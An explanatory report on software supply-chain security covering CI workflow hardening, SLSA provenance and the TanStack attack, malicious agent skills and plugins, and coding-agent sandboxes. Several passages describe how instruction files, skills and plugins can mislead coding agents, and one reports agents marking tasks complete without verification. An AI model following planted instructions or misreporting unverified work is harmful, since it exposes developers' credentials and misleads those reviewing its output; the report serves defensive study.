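A workflow should start with a read-only token, and only jobs that need to write should get write permission. Maintainers of repositories created before February 2023 need to check this setting, because GitHub's read-only default applied only to new repositories. A read-only token limits what a misled agent can do but does not prevent it from being misled. All nine attacks in GitInject still achieved their original aim when the agent could only advise. A maintainer who merges whatever the agent approves loses much of this protection.

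Projects should pin third-party actions to a full commit hash, on release branches as well as the main one. Since August 2025, GitHub has let administrators make any workflow with an unpinned action fail (GitHub, 2025). Enforcement seems more promising than further advice, since many developers surveyed by Kubo and colleagues considered pinning unnecessary or too much work. GitHub (2026) also plans to introduce more narrowly scoped credentials and enforceable network limits on runners. Network limits could have stopped attackers from sending out some stolen secrets, but would not have protected those that tj-actions printed in public logs.

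Jobs that process outsiders' text or code should have no secrets. An AI reviewer usually can't meet this standard because it needs a key to reach its model. The project can give it a separate key with a spending limit and keep every other credential out of the job. If the agent's answer has to change something, a second job can hold the write permission and accept only answers from a fixed list. The Codex workflow already had two jobs, but the second accepted free text from the first.

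Publishing should run in its own job, with credentials that no other job can use. There is less direct evidence for this than for pinning. daily.dev's *GitHub Actions security in Python packages*, which summarises a scan of 152,000 repositories, recommends isolating the publishing job, but none of these studies measured how many attacks that would prevent. Cline's case supports isolation but also shows that a separate workflow is not enough by itself. The publishing job must also not reuse files that a less trusted job could have changed, including cached files. Cached files also played a part in an attack on the TanStack JavaScript packages.

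## What does signed build provenance prove?

People who install a package usually can't see the pipeline that built it. Signed provenance gives them a record they can check of where it came from. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for web applications. The malicious versions had valid provenance that correctly identified the project's repository and release workflow.

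### Hashes, signatures and attestations

Provenance depends on hashes. Changing a single character in a file changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Two people can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same file. This doesn't identify who made it, and an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the hash listed beside it.

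A digital signature links a file to a signer's identity. The signer uses a private key to sign the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key signed that file. A thief who has copied the private key can produce signatures that pass the same check. A signature alone also doesn't show what the signer meant to vouch for, since people might sign a file because they wrote it, tested it or just forwarded it.

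An attestation is a signed statement that makes an explicit claim about one or more files. Many tools use a format from in-toto, a framework for securing software supply chains. An in-toto attestation has a subject, which lists the hashes of the files it covers, and a predicate, which contains the claim. In build provenance, the predicate identifies the build platform and the build's inputs. Other predicates can record a code review or test results. Because the subject identifies files by their hashes, an attacker can't reuse a good package's attestation for a malicious one.

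The in-toto format can express almost any claim about software. The more specific SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specification sets out what provenance must contain, and how well the build platform must protect it, for a package to reach a given level.

### Workflow identity instead of stored keys

Traditionally, a project that signs its releases has to protect a private key for years. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, replaces that key with one that a build job uses once.

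The job first gets an OpenID Connect (OIDC) identity token from GitHub. This short-lived signed statement identifies the repository, workflow and branch. The job's signing tool then generates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the public key to the workflow's identity. The tool signs the attestation with the private key and then discards that key. Sigstore records the signature in Rekor, a public log in which nobody can change old entries. Anyone who checks the signature later can use the log to confirm that it was made before the certificate expired.

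Once the job has finished, no signing key is left to steal. While it is running, however, any code that obtains the identity token can request a certificate from Fulcio, which can't distinguish that code from the intended build step. The log would still record the signature, so maintainers who monitored it might notice a release they had not made.

The npm registry uses the same kind of token to decide who may publish a package. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) explains that a maintainer registers a repository, a workflow's file name and an environment name with npm, which then accepts releases from that workflow without a stored password or token. Publishing this way also creates provenance automatically. Maintainers can then block traditional tokens, according to npm's documentation.

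This would have made the Nx attack harder, because the attackers stole a stored publishing token that they could use from anywhere. But many projects could not give up stored tokens immediately. Until September 2026, a package could have only one trusted publishing configuration, and GitHub acknowledges in *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) that some maintainers had kept a long-lived token for releases the configuration didn't cover. Trusted publishing has also had at least one serious flaw, which left more than 1,500 packages open to attackers (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*).

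### What the SLSA levels require

Version 1.2 of SLSA has a Build track, which covers how source code becomes a package, and a Source track, which covers how changes get into the source code. A package that meets no requirements is at Level 0.

| Level | What it requires | What it mainly protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build Level 1 | A record of how the platform built the package, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as releasing from the wrong commit |
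| Build Level 2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| Build Level 3 | A platform that stops builds from influencing each other and keeps signing secrets away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |
| Source Level 1 | Version control | Confusion about which version of the code is which |
| Source Level 2 | A complete history that nobody can rewrite, with provenance for each new revision | Changes that nobody can trace |
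| Source Level 3 | Continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules on protected branches | People bypassing those rules |
| Source Level 4 | Agreement by two trusted people to every change on those branches | One person adding malicious code alone |

Anyone can forge a Level 1 provenance record. Forging a Level 2 record takes a deliberate attack, though according to the specification this "may be easy to perform". Forging a Level 3 record requires exploiting a vulnerability in the build platform, which most adversaries cannot do.

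Build provenance can identify the commit that went into a package, but it doesn't show whether anyone reviewed that commit. Source provenance, which SLSA covers in its Source track, lets a consumer also require that two people approved the commit. The guarantee starts when a project turns on the review control, and it resets if the project turns the control off for a while. SLSA lets each hosting service choose the detailed format of its source provenance, and the service issues a standard summary for consumers to check.

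A package's SLSA level does not depend on the levels of its dependencies, so a Level 3 package can contain code from Level 0 packages. SLSA keeps the levels separate so that projects can improve without waiting for the most obscure package in their dependency chain. The rule is sensible for adoption, but people can easily misread a high level as covering everything in the package.

### What a consumer has to check

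Provenance protects nobody unless somebody checks it. The basic check is a conjunction, so a package fails if any one condition is false:

accept = (the hash matches) AND (the signer is trusted) AND (the builder is the expected one) AND (the source repository and branch are the expected ones)

The consumer needs to know what values to expect in the provenance, and SLSA suggests several ways to find out. The package's producer can publish the correct values, or the consumer can accept the first version and raise an alert if a later one comes from somewhere else. In the Go programming language, a package's name is the address of its repository, so the name identifies the expected source. SLSA also recommends rejecting any other input that someone outside the build could have supplied and that the consumer doesn't recognise.

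A registry can do the check when someone uploads a package, which protects all its users. npm does part of this check when it matches a release to a registered repository and workflow. Consumers can repeat the check when they download the package, in case someone has tampered with the registry.

If every condition holds, the consumer knows that the expected platform produced this exact file in a build that started from the expected source, but not whether that source was safe or whether anything else got into the build.

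### How TanStack's malicious packages passed

According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), which summarises the project's postmortem, the attacker combined three weaknesses. One workflow ran code from outsiders' pull requests with the project's own access, that workflow shared a cache with the release workflow, and code inside a running job could extract the job's identity token. The tampered cache brought the attacker's code into the release workflow, where it used the token to publish directly to npm.

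According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), all 84 versions were published within about six minutes. The attacker did not modify the release workflow itself. The malware stole credentials from anyone who installed an affected version and spread to other packages the victim maintained. SLSA's maintainers report in their analysis that the attack reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

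Their analysis makes it possible to apply the consumer's check line by line:

| Condition | What it would normally catch | The malicious TanStack packages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hash matches | A file that someone changed after the build | The attestations described the malicious files themselves | Pass |
| The signer is trusted | A forged attestation | Sigstore had accepted the project's genuine workflow identity | Pass |
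| The builder is the expected one | A package built on an attacker's machine | A runner hosted by GitHub | Pass |
| The repository is the expected one | A package built from an impostor's copy | TanStack's own repository | Pass |
| The branch and workflow are the expected ones | A release from an experimental branch | The release workflow on the main branch | Pass |

A consumer who checked the same conditions more strictly would not have done better, because every value was correct. The Source track would not have helped either. Nobody had merged the attacker's pull request, so the main branch contained no malicious change for two-person review to reject.

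Both runs that published malicious packages failed because the workflow's tests caught a problem, but by then the attacker's code had already published the packages. Standard provenance-checking tools do not check whether a run succeeded. SLSA's maintainers suggest an alert for any package published by a failed run, which they think could have shortened the exposure by hours. The alert would take little work to add, although an attacker who expected it could try to let the run finish normally.

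### Level 2 or Level 3?

Several reports described the malicious packages as having valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. SLSA's maintainers replied that the signatures were valid but the level was wrong, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2.

A valid signature cannot establish a level. According to the specification, consumers keep a list of the builders they trust and the highest level at which they trust each one. After checking the signature, they look up the builder in that list and treat an unlisted builder as Level 1. Two consumers can therefore reach different conclusions about the same package.

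The level matters because it determines what GitHub and npm had promised. Level 2 doesn't require a platform to isolate builds from one another. Level 3 does, and its rules prohibit three things that happened in the TanStack attack:

- One build put false entries into a cache that another build used.
- A build's own steps gained access to the identity that signs provenance.
- One build influenced the environment of a later one.

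The platform that built the packages was at Level 2 and had never offered the isolation that Level 3 requires, so the attack exploited a missing protection. If the platform had really met Level 3, the attack would have shown that SLSA's isolation rules were inadequate. The provenance accurately recorded a compromised build, and the mistake was to treat that record as evidence that the build had been isolated.

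SLSA's maintainers have an interest in defending their framework, but their reply can be checked against the specification, which names cache poisoning among the things a Level 3 platform must make impossible.

The claim that Level 3 would have prevented the attack is sound for the route through the cache. It does not extend to the workflow that ran outsiders' code, because SLSA has no rules about which events may start a workflow. An attacker could use the same mistake to steal a publishing credential and upload a package from elsewhere. That package would lack Level 3 provenance, but this would protect only consumers who required it.

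Level 3 also doesn't protect a build from malicious dependencies. If a build downloads one in the ordinary way, the platform can isolate the build perfectly and still sign a malicious package. The specification describes Level 3 as "limited to ensuring that a well-intentioned build runs securely".

Projects that use GitHub can reach Level 3 by building their packages with a shared, reusable workflow instead of writing their own workflow. As SLSA's maintainers point out, this moves trust from each project's developers to whoever controls the shared workflow. That is usually an improvement, because one workflow is easier to protect than thousands, but if the shared workflow were compromised, every project that uses it would be affected.

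Level 2 still helps against someone who uploads a fake package under a similar name or publishes from another machine with a stolen token. That person can't produce provenance from the real project's pipeline, so consumers who require it will reject the package.

### What GitHub changed

GitHub restricted the cache about six weeks after the attack. Its changelog entry of 26 June, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), explains that every workflow run could previously write to the cache, including runs that outsiders could start. A run now gets read-only access if it uses the cache of the project's default branch (usually the main one) and someone other than a collaborator could have triggered it.

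The restriction covers runs triggered by issue comments or by `pull_request_target`, the trigger in TanStack's vulnerable workflow. Runs started by a push, on a schedule or manually can still write to the cache. Ordinary pull request runs can too, because their cache is separate from the default branch's. When GitHub blocks a write, the job logs a warning and continues, so few projects should notice more than slower runs.

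This closes the route that the TanStack attacker used. It should also close the route from Cline's issue-sorting agent to its release workflow, since anyone can open an issue. npm's provenance still does not meet Level 3, because trusted runs share a cache and code inside a release job can reach the job's identity token.

A week earlier, GitHub (2026) had changed the action that copies a project's code onto the runner. Version 7 of the action blocks common attempts to fetch an outsider's unreviewed code in a privileged workflow. GitHub also added this protection to earlier versions, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026). Projects that pin the action to a commit hash will get the protection only when they update the hash.

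Projects can also add their own protections. GitHub now offers a cache-mode setting, which it describes as a way to give each workflow or job only the cache access it needs. TanStack removed the `pull_request_target` trigger, pinned all its actions to commit hashes and began scanning its workflows with zizmor. It also replaced its cache set-up with a more conservative one, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*.

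Attackers continued to publish malicious packages with valid provenance after these changes. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that ten malicious versions of a tool that generates code for web applications appeared on npm in August 2026, all with valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) describes another case from September. Consumers therefore can't treat the TanStack case as an exception that GitHub has fixed.

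### Approval from outside the pipeline

All the evidence in TanStack's provenance came from the pipeline the attacker had entered. One remedy is to require something the pipeline cannot supply. For example, npm's staged publishing holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. An attacker then has to compromise both the workflow and a maintainer's login. Since September 2026, maintainers have also had to wait for npm's malware scan to finish before they can approve a staged version.

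Staged publishing would probably have given TanStack's maintainers a chance to stop the attack, since they would have received a request to approve 84 versions they had not planned. It is less certain to work when an attacker tampers with a release the maintainers are expecting. They would then have to inspect the finished package to notice the tampering, and many people would approve it because the version number looked right.

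In the online discussion that InfoQ reported, some programmers argued that npm should instead let authors sign their own packages, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. One commenter described buying the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. With a password reset, the commenter could then have shipped code to about 70,000 companies. The attack would have failed if users' tools had required a signature from a key on the author's own machine.

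Another commenter replied that a compromised build system will sign malicious packages as readily as good ones. This objection holds for keys that the build system can use, but is weaker for a key that only the author holds. Even then, authors who sign whatever the pipeline gives them add little protection. Checking that a package is what it should be requires comparing it with something the pipeline did not produce.

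### What reproducible builds would add

A build is reproducible if repeating it with the same inputs produces a bit-for-bit identical file. Independent parties, called rebuilders, can then build the package from the same source on their own machines and compare the hashes.

Independently rebuilding the packages and comparing the results with the published versions would have caught the TanStack attack, if the packages were reproducible. The malware entered through the cache and was not in the source on the main branch, so a rebuilder with a separate, clean cache would have produced a different package. The same comparison could have exposed the SolarWinds attack, in which malware swapped a source file only while the product was compiling.

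The table assumes that a consumer checks provenance, or waits for a rebuilder's result, before installing anything.

| What the attacker does | Level 2 provenance | Level 3 provenance | Independent rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads a package from another machine with a stolen token | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Tampers with a release through a shared cache | Misses it | Prevents it | Detects it |
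| Takes control of the build platform itself | Misses it | Can miss it | Detects it |
| Poisons a dependency that the build uses | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it if the rebuilder uses the same version |
| Gets malicious code accepted into the source | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

In the last case, every honest rebuilder would reproduce the malicious package, and the matching hashes might give users false confidence. Source Level 4 addresses this threat by requiring two people to agree to each change, but it works only if at least one recognises the malicious code.

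Rebuilders also need to be technically independent, because an attacker can compromise all of them in the same way if they run the same vulnerable build software. In an extreme case, if every rebuilder used Thompson's altered compiler to compile the Unix login program, they would all get identical files with the same hidden password.

Making builds reproducible also takes work. Many build tools insert the current time into their output or process files in an unpredictable order, so two untampered builds of the same source can differ. Until a project removes these differences, a rebuilder can learn very little from a mismatch. Companies with private source code would also have to share it with outsiders or run several independent build systems themselves. For these reasons, SLSA accepts independent reproduction as one way to meet its requirements but does not demand it. An early draft included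 reproducible builds in a Level 4, which a future version may bring back.

Rebuilders can also publish their own copies of packages. Consumers who install those copies don't depend on the original project's pipeline, even if the build is not perfectly reproducible. But they have to trust the rebuilder, which becomes an attractive target for attackers.

### What NIST asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that software producers collect, protect and share provenance data for the components of each release (task PS.3.2 in its Secure Software Development Framework). A mapping between NIST's tasks and P-SSCRM, another supply-chain framework, links PS.3.2 to the activities of delivering provenance and delivering a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product.

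NIST published version 1.1 of the framework in February 2022 and a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024. It released a draft of version 1.2, *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), in December 2025. The draft's additions include a practice on delivering software updates reliably, according to a NIST presentation.

SLSA's specification compares a bill of materials to the ingredient label on food, and its own requirements to the safety rules that make the label credible. NIST's PS.3.2 is closer to the label, because it calls for producers to keep and share provenance information but does not set a level of isolation for the build that generates it. A supplier could therefore satisfy PS.3.2 with Level 2 provenance like TanStack's, so a customer who wants isolated builds should ask for Build Level 3 explicitly.

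## Can provenance cover instruction files, plugins and agent-written changes?

Build provenance connects a package to its source commit. Coding agents also depend on material that never goes through a build, such as instruction files, skills and plugins, which people often copy from one project to another. When an agent commits a change, git records an author and the altered lines, but not the model, tools or instructions used to produce them. Hashes and signatures can in principle cover both gaps, though few projects use them that way yet.

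### What projects leave unpinned

Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, scanned 3,171 public GitHub repositories in September 2026. Of these, 511 were collections of skills. The other 2,660 were setups, which combined at least two kinds of agent configuration. The researchers counted six kinds of fault:

| Fault | Setups affected | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MCP server package without a fixed version | 260 (9.8%) | The same configuration can start different code later |
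| Skill that approves broad tool use in advance | 101 (3.8%) | The agent asks less often while using the skill |
| Settings that approve broad command execution in advance | 67 (2.5%) | The agent can run many commands without asking |
| Skill without the standard header | 60 (2.3%) | Some products may not load it correctly |
| Helper agent without a description | 22 (0.8%) | Claude Code skips it |
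| Skill header without a description | 4 (0.2%) | Some products may not load it correctly |

The first three faults concern security, and 409 setups (15.4%) had at least one of them. Unpinned servers are more common than the table suggests, because only 1,063 setups configured MCP servers, and 24.5% of those left at least one unpinned. If an attacker publishes a malicious version, as attackers have done with Nx, of an unpinned server's package, that version can run on a developer's machine even if nobody changes the project. A locally stored copy of the old version may delay this.

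These counts cover what projects declare, not successful attacks. A sandbox or a company policy might make a broad permission harmless. The researchers searched for repositories that advertise agent tools and left out those with only an instruction file, so the rates don't describe GitHub as a whole.

Even the meaning of a setting can be hard to establish. The researchers' scanner and a separate program that checked its results both wrongly treated one common permission as allowing arbitrary commands, so the check missed the error. The researchers removed 62 findings because Claude Code's documentation excludes the dangerous uses of that permission.

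### Skills that spread by copying

Most skills don't have a version to pin. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.43 million public skills in *Skills Are Not Islands* and found that only 20.12% declared a version. A name doesn't identify a skill either, since 58.73% of skills shared a name with at least one other skill, usually one with different contents. More than a third of the skills depended on another skill, a software package or an outside service, but only 1.40% had a field that could declare such dependencies.

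A reviewer who reads only the skill's own file can therefore miss most of what it brings in. One skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 named three other skills and no packages, but through those three it depended on 1,754 packages. Jia and colleagues also searched for text patterns associated with risks such as credential theft. Depending on the risk, 60% to 78% of the affected skills had the pattern only through a dependency. A matching pattern doesn't prove malice, and the share was much lower for skills that security companies had publicly reported as malicious, where 26 of the 194 affected skills (13%) were exposed only through a dependency.

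*Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) used git histories to reconstruct 2,193,119 times a repository acquired a skill. Only 20.9% of copies adopted a later edit of their source. Earlier research found that 47% to 84% of copied code files adopted security fixes, but the comparison is loose because Seddik counted edits of every kind.

A copy that doesn't follow its source is accidentally pinned to one version, so an attacker who takes over the original repository can't alter it. But if that version was already harmful, a correction at the source will rarely reach the copy.

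It is also hard to work out later where a copy came from. In 1,534 folders, the program that installed the skill had recorded its source. Seddik's reconstruction matched that record in only 26.7% of them, because it tended to attribute skills to large catalogues that had held them earlier. This is a good reason to record the source at installation.

Knowing the publisher would have helped against many of the malicious skills found so far. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,944 malicious skills, of which 703 came from public registries and most of the rest from a language model. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703, so blocking those accounts would have removed most of those skills, at least until the attackers opened new accounts. Of the 703, 86.3% required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Another skill added a session-start hook to Claude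 Code's settings, so the attacker's code ran in every later session even if the user never used the skill again.

Guo and colleagues also compared nine scanners made for skills, in 12 configurations. Sentry's scanner, when it used a language model, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of 4,000 popular, presumably harmless ones. VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, flagged only four of the harmless skills but caught just 21.6% of the malicious ones. (The paper's abstract attributes the 98.4% to code injection and describes a collapse on prompt injection. Its results list only 64 misses among all 3,944 malicious skills, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse.)

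Sentry's false alarms would be a serious burden in a real marketplace. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on the ClawHub marketplace, or about 2%. If 2% of 10,000 skills were malicious, Sentry would correctly flag about 197 and wrongly flag about 2,300, so only about one alert in 13 would be real. People would still have to review the flagged skills and then make sure that agents load the versions they approved.

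### Locking configuration with hashes

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) proposes managing agent configuration the way package managers handle dependencies. A registry stores a hash of each approved skill or agent definition. During installation, a program hashes the downloaded file and stops if the result doesn't match the stored hash. It then lists what it installed in a lockfile and adds an HMAC of the list, a kind of hash that requires a secret key. Ordinary code does these checks, so an attacker can't use persuasive text to get around them.

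By default, the stamp protects against accidents such as a bad merge, but not against malware. The program derives the key from the lockfile's location on the machine, and Madatha acknowledges that a process running as the same user can read the key and forge a valid stamp. This is a serious limitation for coding agents, because a malicious dependency or test usually runs as the same user. An organisation could sign the lockfile with a key stored elsewhere, but Madatha's software doesn't support that yet.

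The design also measures how much a text has drifted from its last reviewed version. It divides the number of distinct words the two versions share by the number of distinct words in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A score of 0.8 or higher counts as low risk. If someone adds ten new words to a text with 100 distinct words, the score is 100/110, or about 0.91. Ten words are enough for a harmful instruction, so this measure is useful only for detecting large rewrites.

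In Madatha's tests, the software rejected all ten tampered files, all 15 definitions that requested too much access, and all 20 dangerous commands or file paths. Madatha built these examples to be caught and explains that they show nothing about how well the system would work in practice.

Madatha surveyed 10,008 repositories to show that agent configuration needs such management, and reports that 10.1% of configuration files were exact copies across independent projects. But about 80% of those files were GitHub workflows, so the figure doesn't measure how often people copy agent configuration. The survey gives better evidence that people rarely revise it. Of the 6,145 agent files, 58% had only one commit, though this is partly because the files were new, with a median age of four months.

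### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

Vaughan (2026), in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, reports that plugins can package skills and MCP configuration together, and that since August 2026 they have had a shared format backed by OpenAI, Microsoft and others. Marketplaces can pin a plugin to a reviewed commit, so users keep getting the same code even if the plugin's repository changes.

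On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed that this protection had failed in four products. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the agent install other code while the pin still appeared to work. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex also update plugins automatically by default. A plugin already in use could therefore become malicious without the developer doing anything.

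The attack worked without breaking the pinned hash, because the four harnesses used it only to specify the version they wanted and never compared it with the commit they installed. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as one line of code that makes this comparison and stops if the two differ. Madatha's installer makes a similar comparison.

AIR reported the flaw to the vendors in June. According to Constantin, by 21 September the flaw was fixed in Claude Code from version 2.1.179 and in Codex from version 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not intend to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

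The attacker had to control the plugin's repository, which is realistic. AIR reports that repository takeovers had already hijacked 925 skills used by 134,000 agents. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise weaknesses in other marketplaces. But its argument that a marketplace could not fully fix this flaw is sound, because a marketplace can publish the right hash but can't make the harness check it.

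A pin therefore protects users only if the harness verifies what it receives before running it. Developers can't tell from a project's configuration whether the harness does this, since the same pin could protect users in one version of Claude Code but not in an earlier one.

Even a verified pin covers only the code that reaches the developer's machine. Some plugins connect to an MCP server that someone else runs, and that operator can change what the server returns without a commit, a review or a CI run (Red Hat, 2026).

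### Recording how an agent made a change

A commit may contain no trace of the poisoned text that influenced it. In *Agentic process evidence* (2026), Kainan and Hershman, two researchers at the software company JFrog, propose a signed record that links each commit to the agent sessions that affected it. The record uses the in-toto format, with the commit as its subject. The table shows the record's main contents and how an investigator could use them.

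| Contents of the record | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|
| A hash and location for each session's log | What the agent read, ran and answered |
| The harness and model, with versions | Which other changes came from the same product or model |
| The tools and MCP servers used | Whether a compromised tool played a part |
| The instructions and policies supplied | Whether planted text reached the model |
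| The responsible owner and human reviewers | Who accepted the change |
| The task, result, and start and end times | What the agent was supposed to be doing, and when |

NVIDIA's demonstration shows why the session record should include the instructions given to the agent. The AGENTS.md file that misled Codex existed only during the build, so a later investigator might have found the strange code change without finding its cause. A copy of the instructions in the record would have linked the change to the file.

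The proposed format requires every record to name the harness and an accountable owner, but the model, tools, instructions and reviewers are optional. A team that wants to investigate poisoning should make the optional fields compulsory in its own rules.

Kainan and Hershman's design keeps the logs and signing key out of reach of the agent's tools so that the agent can't rewrite its own record. A separate check blocks the merge or release of any change whose record is missing or invalid. This check must fail explicitly, because GitHub treats a skipped check as satisfied. The researchers don't report a working deployment. JFrog sells software for storing packages and their records, so it would benefit if companies adopted the approach.

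A record can also show whether anyone checked the agent's work. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) studied 45 real coding-agent sessions from April to October 2026. They estimate that 23.4% of episodes in which an agent edited code ended without independent verification after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Agents also marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code, and 186 of these (57.8%) had no proof of completion between the edit and the claim.

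The first estimate depends on a program that classified the agents' actions, and the uncorrected rate ranged from 25.1% to 42.1% across four versions of that program. A sample of 45 sessions is also too small to represent developers in general. An unverified edit may be good, and verification doesn't rule out a malicious one, especially if the attacker has changed the tests used to verify it.

Investigators may also have to follow a file from one session to another. When a later session reused something from an earlier one, the median gap was 8.8 days. A method that looked for sessions within ten minutes of each other found only six of the 24 linked pairs. Comparing contents is therefore a better way to trace a planted file than comparing session times.

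Detailed logs can expose credentials. Khan and K S found strings that looked like credentials in 16 of the 45 sessions, and the attacker who altered the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace had started with credentials from such logs. Khan and K S's system, Soei, avoids this by storing descriptions of events without file contents. But in a case like NVIDIA's, a team could not recover the instructions from a record without contents once the file was gone. It could recover them from Kainan and Hershman's complete logs, so a team that keeps such logs has to protect them as carefully as its passwords.

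### Does a signature make an instruction safer?

A signature on an instruction file shows who approved it, but not whether it is safe to follow. Kainan and Hershman accept a similar limit for their own records, where a valid signature shows that the expected signer produced the record, but not that it is complete or true. Maintainers could sign a rules file like Pillar Security's without noticing its hidden text. An attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account and signing key could sign any file. TanStack's malicious packages similarly carried valid provenance.

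A signature can still limit who can give the agent instructions, even if it doesn't prove that a file is safe. A harness that loaded only files signed by the project's maintainers would have ignored the instruction files that outsiders submitted in the GitInject tests, regardless of the model. The attacker would have needed a maintainer's key or a maintainer willing to sign the file.

This benefit depends on the harness checking the signature each time it loads a file, and on keeping the key away from the project's own code. It applies only to files that the harness loads as instructions, so the agent would still read unsigned issues, web pages and test output.

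Signed records can speed up an investigation too. If a tool or skill turns out to be malicious, a team can use the records to look up which sessions used it and which commits those sessions affected. Without records, the team has to search its machines and projects for copies, which may have new names.

Seddik's study offers indirect evidence that knowing how skills spread can help prevent harm. Seddik used data from before 1 April 2026 to rank repositories by how likely others were to copy from them. Reviewing the top 100 and removing their high-risk skills would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of such skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 repositories with the most stars. Skills were classed as high-risk for capabilities such as bundled programs, not for confirmed malice. Even the best ranking in hindsight would have prevented only about a quarter of the adoptions, because roughly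 half involved new skills.

The case for signing is therefore much stronger for attacks by strangers than for attacks through hijacked maintainers. None of these studies measured how many attacks signed instruction files would stop. For pull requests, a project could get much of the same protection without signatures by having its review agent load instruction files only from the main branch, where maintainers have already accepted them.

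## What does isolation prevent, and where has it failed?

Pins, signatures and provenance help a team decide what to let into a development environment. Isolation limits the damage from a wrong decision by restricting what a program can read, change and send while it runs. It can work even when neither the user nor the model has noticed the malicious code.

### What each layer enforces

With approval prompts, the harness shows a command to the user or a classifier model and runs it only if they approve. The prompt doesn't limit what the command does after that, so the command can do whatever the user's account allows.

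An operating-system sandbox limits the files and network addresses a command can use while it runs. The harness sets these limits when it starts the command, and any program the command starts gets the same limits. Claude Code uses Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, and a Linux tool called bubblewrap. According to Anthropic, the limits hold even if a command does more than its name suggests, as a test command would if the tests were poisoned.

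However, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Its file tools follow permission rules instead, and hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. The sandbox therefore helps on the task route but leaves the settings route open. For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a wrapper called the sandbox runtime.

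A container gives the agent its own file system and tools but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine. How much it protects depends on what the developer puts inside. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs in a development container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including Codex's credentials. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it is more strongly separated from the host. If the machine is deleted after one task, any malware installed on it is deleted too. GitHub recommends its own hosted runners for its Copilot agent because each session gets a fresh virtual machine.

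Network limits control where a program can send data. In Claude Code's sandbox, a command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the requested hostname against a list of allowed domains.

A secret broker keeps credentials outside the sandbox and adds them to requests on the way out. Claude Code can mask a credential so that the command receives only a placeholder, and a proxy substitutes the real value when the request goes to a permitted host. Docker uses a similar proxy for Cursor's login in its sandboxes, so the credential stays on the host machine.

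A broker stops malware from copying a key and using it elsewhere later, but malware can still use the key during the session because the proxy adds the credential to its requests too. The credential's permissions and the list of hosts that may receive it therefore still matter. If a user masks a credential in Claude Code without naming any hosts, the proxy will supply it to any allowed domain.

### What the products do by default

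Willison (2026), a software developer, complains that makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. The vendors of the main coding agents do publish their defaults but often change them, so the table gives the date of each vendor's documentation, including GitHub's page on its firewall and Cursor's *Run Modes*.

| Product and date | Isolation | What commands can read | Network |
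|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's machine, 21 October 2026 | Sandbox off until the user turns it on | Whatever the user can; nearly the same with the sandbox on | Open; with the sandbox on, each new domain needs approval |
| Codex on the user's machine, 7 June 2026 | Sandbox on; writing limited to the project and temporary folders | Nearly everything the user can | Off |
| Codex in OpenAI's cloud, 7 June 2026 | Container | The container's contents | On during setup, then off |
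| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, 25 August 2026 | Temporary machine | The machine's contents | Firewall that allows GitHub and common package sources |
| Cursor on the user's machine, 24 November 2026 | Sandbox on for shell commands that can work inside it | Nearly everything the user can | Built-in list of nearly 100 domain entries, plus the user's and project's own |

Codex has the strictest network default. None of the three local products hides the rest of the developer's files by default, so a poisoned test can usually read credentials even when it runs in a sandbox. The table's entry for what Codex can read is based on an April 2026 finding from Duke University.

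Vendors have since added ways to close this gap. OpenAI's *Permissions*, from July 2026, describes beta profiles that can deny access to chosen files. On 1 October, Cursor introduced a mode that prompts the user before the agent reads anything outside the project. Claude Code has a similar setting and can also block individual credential files, but it has no built-in list of these files, so users have to name each one.

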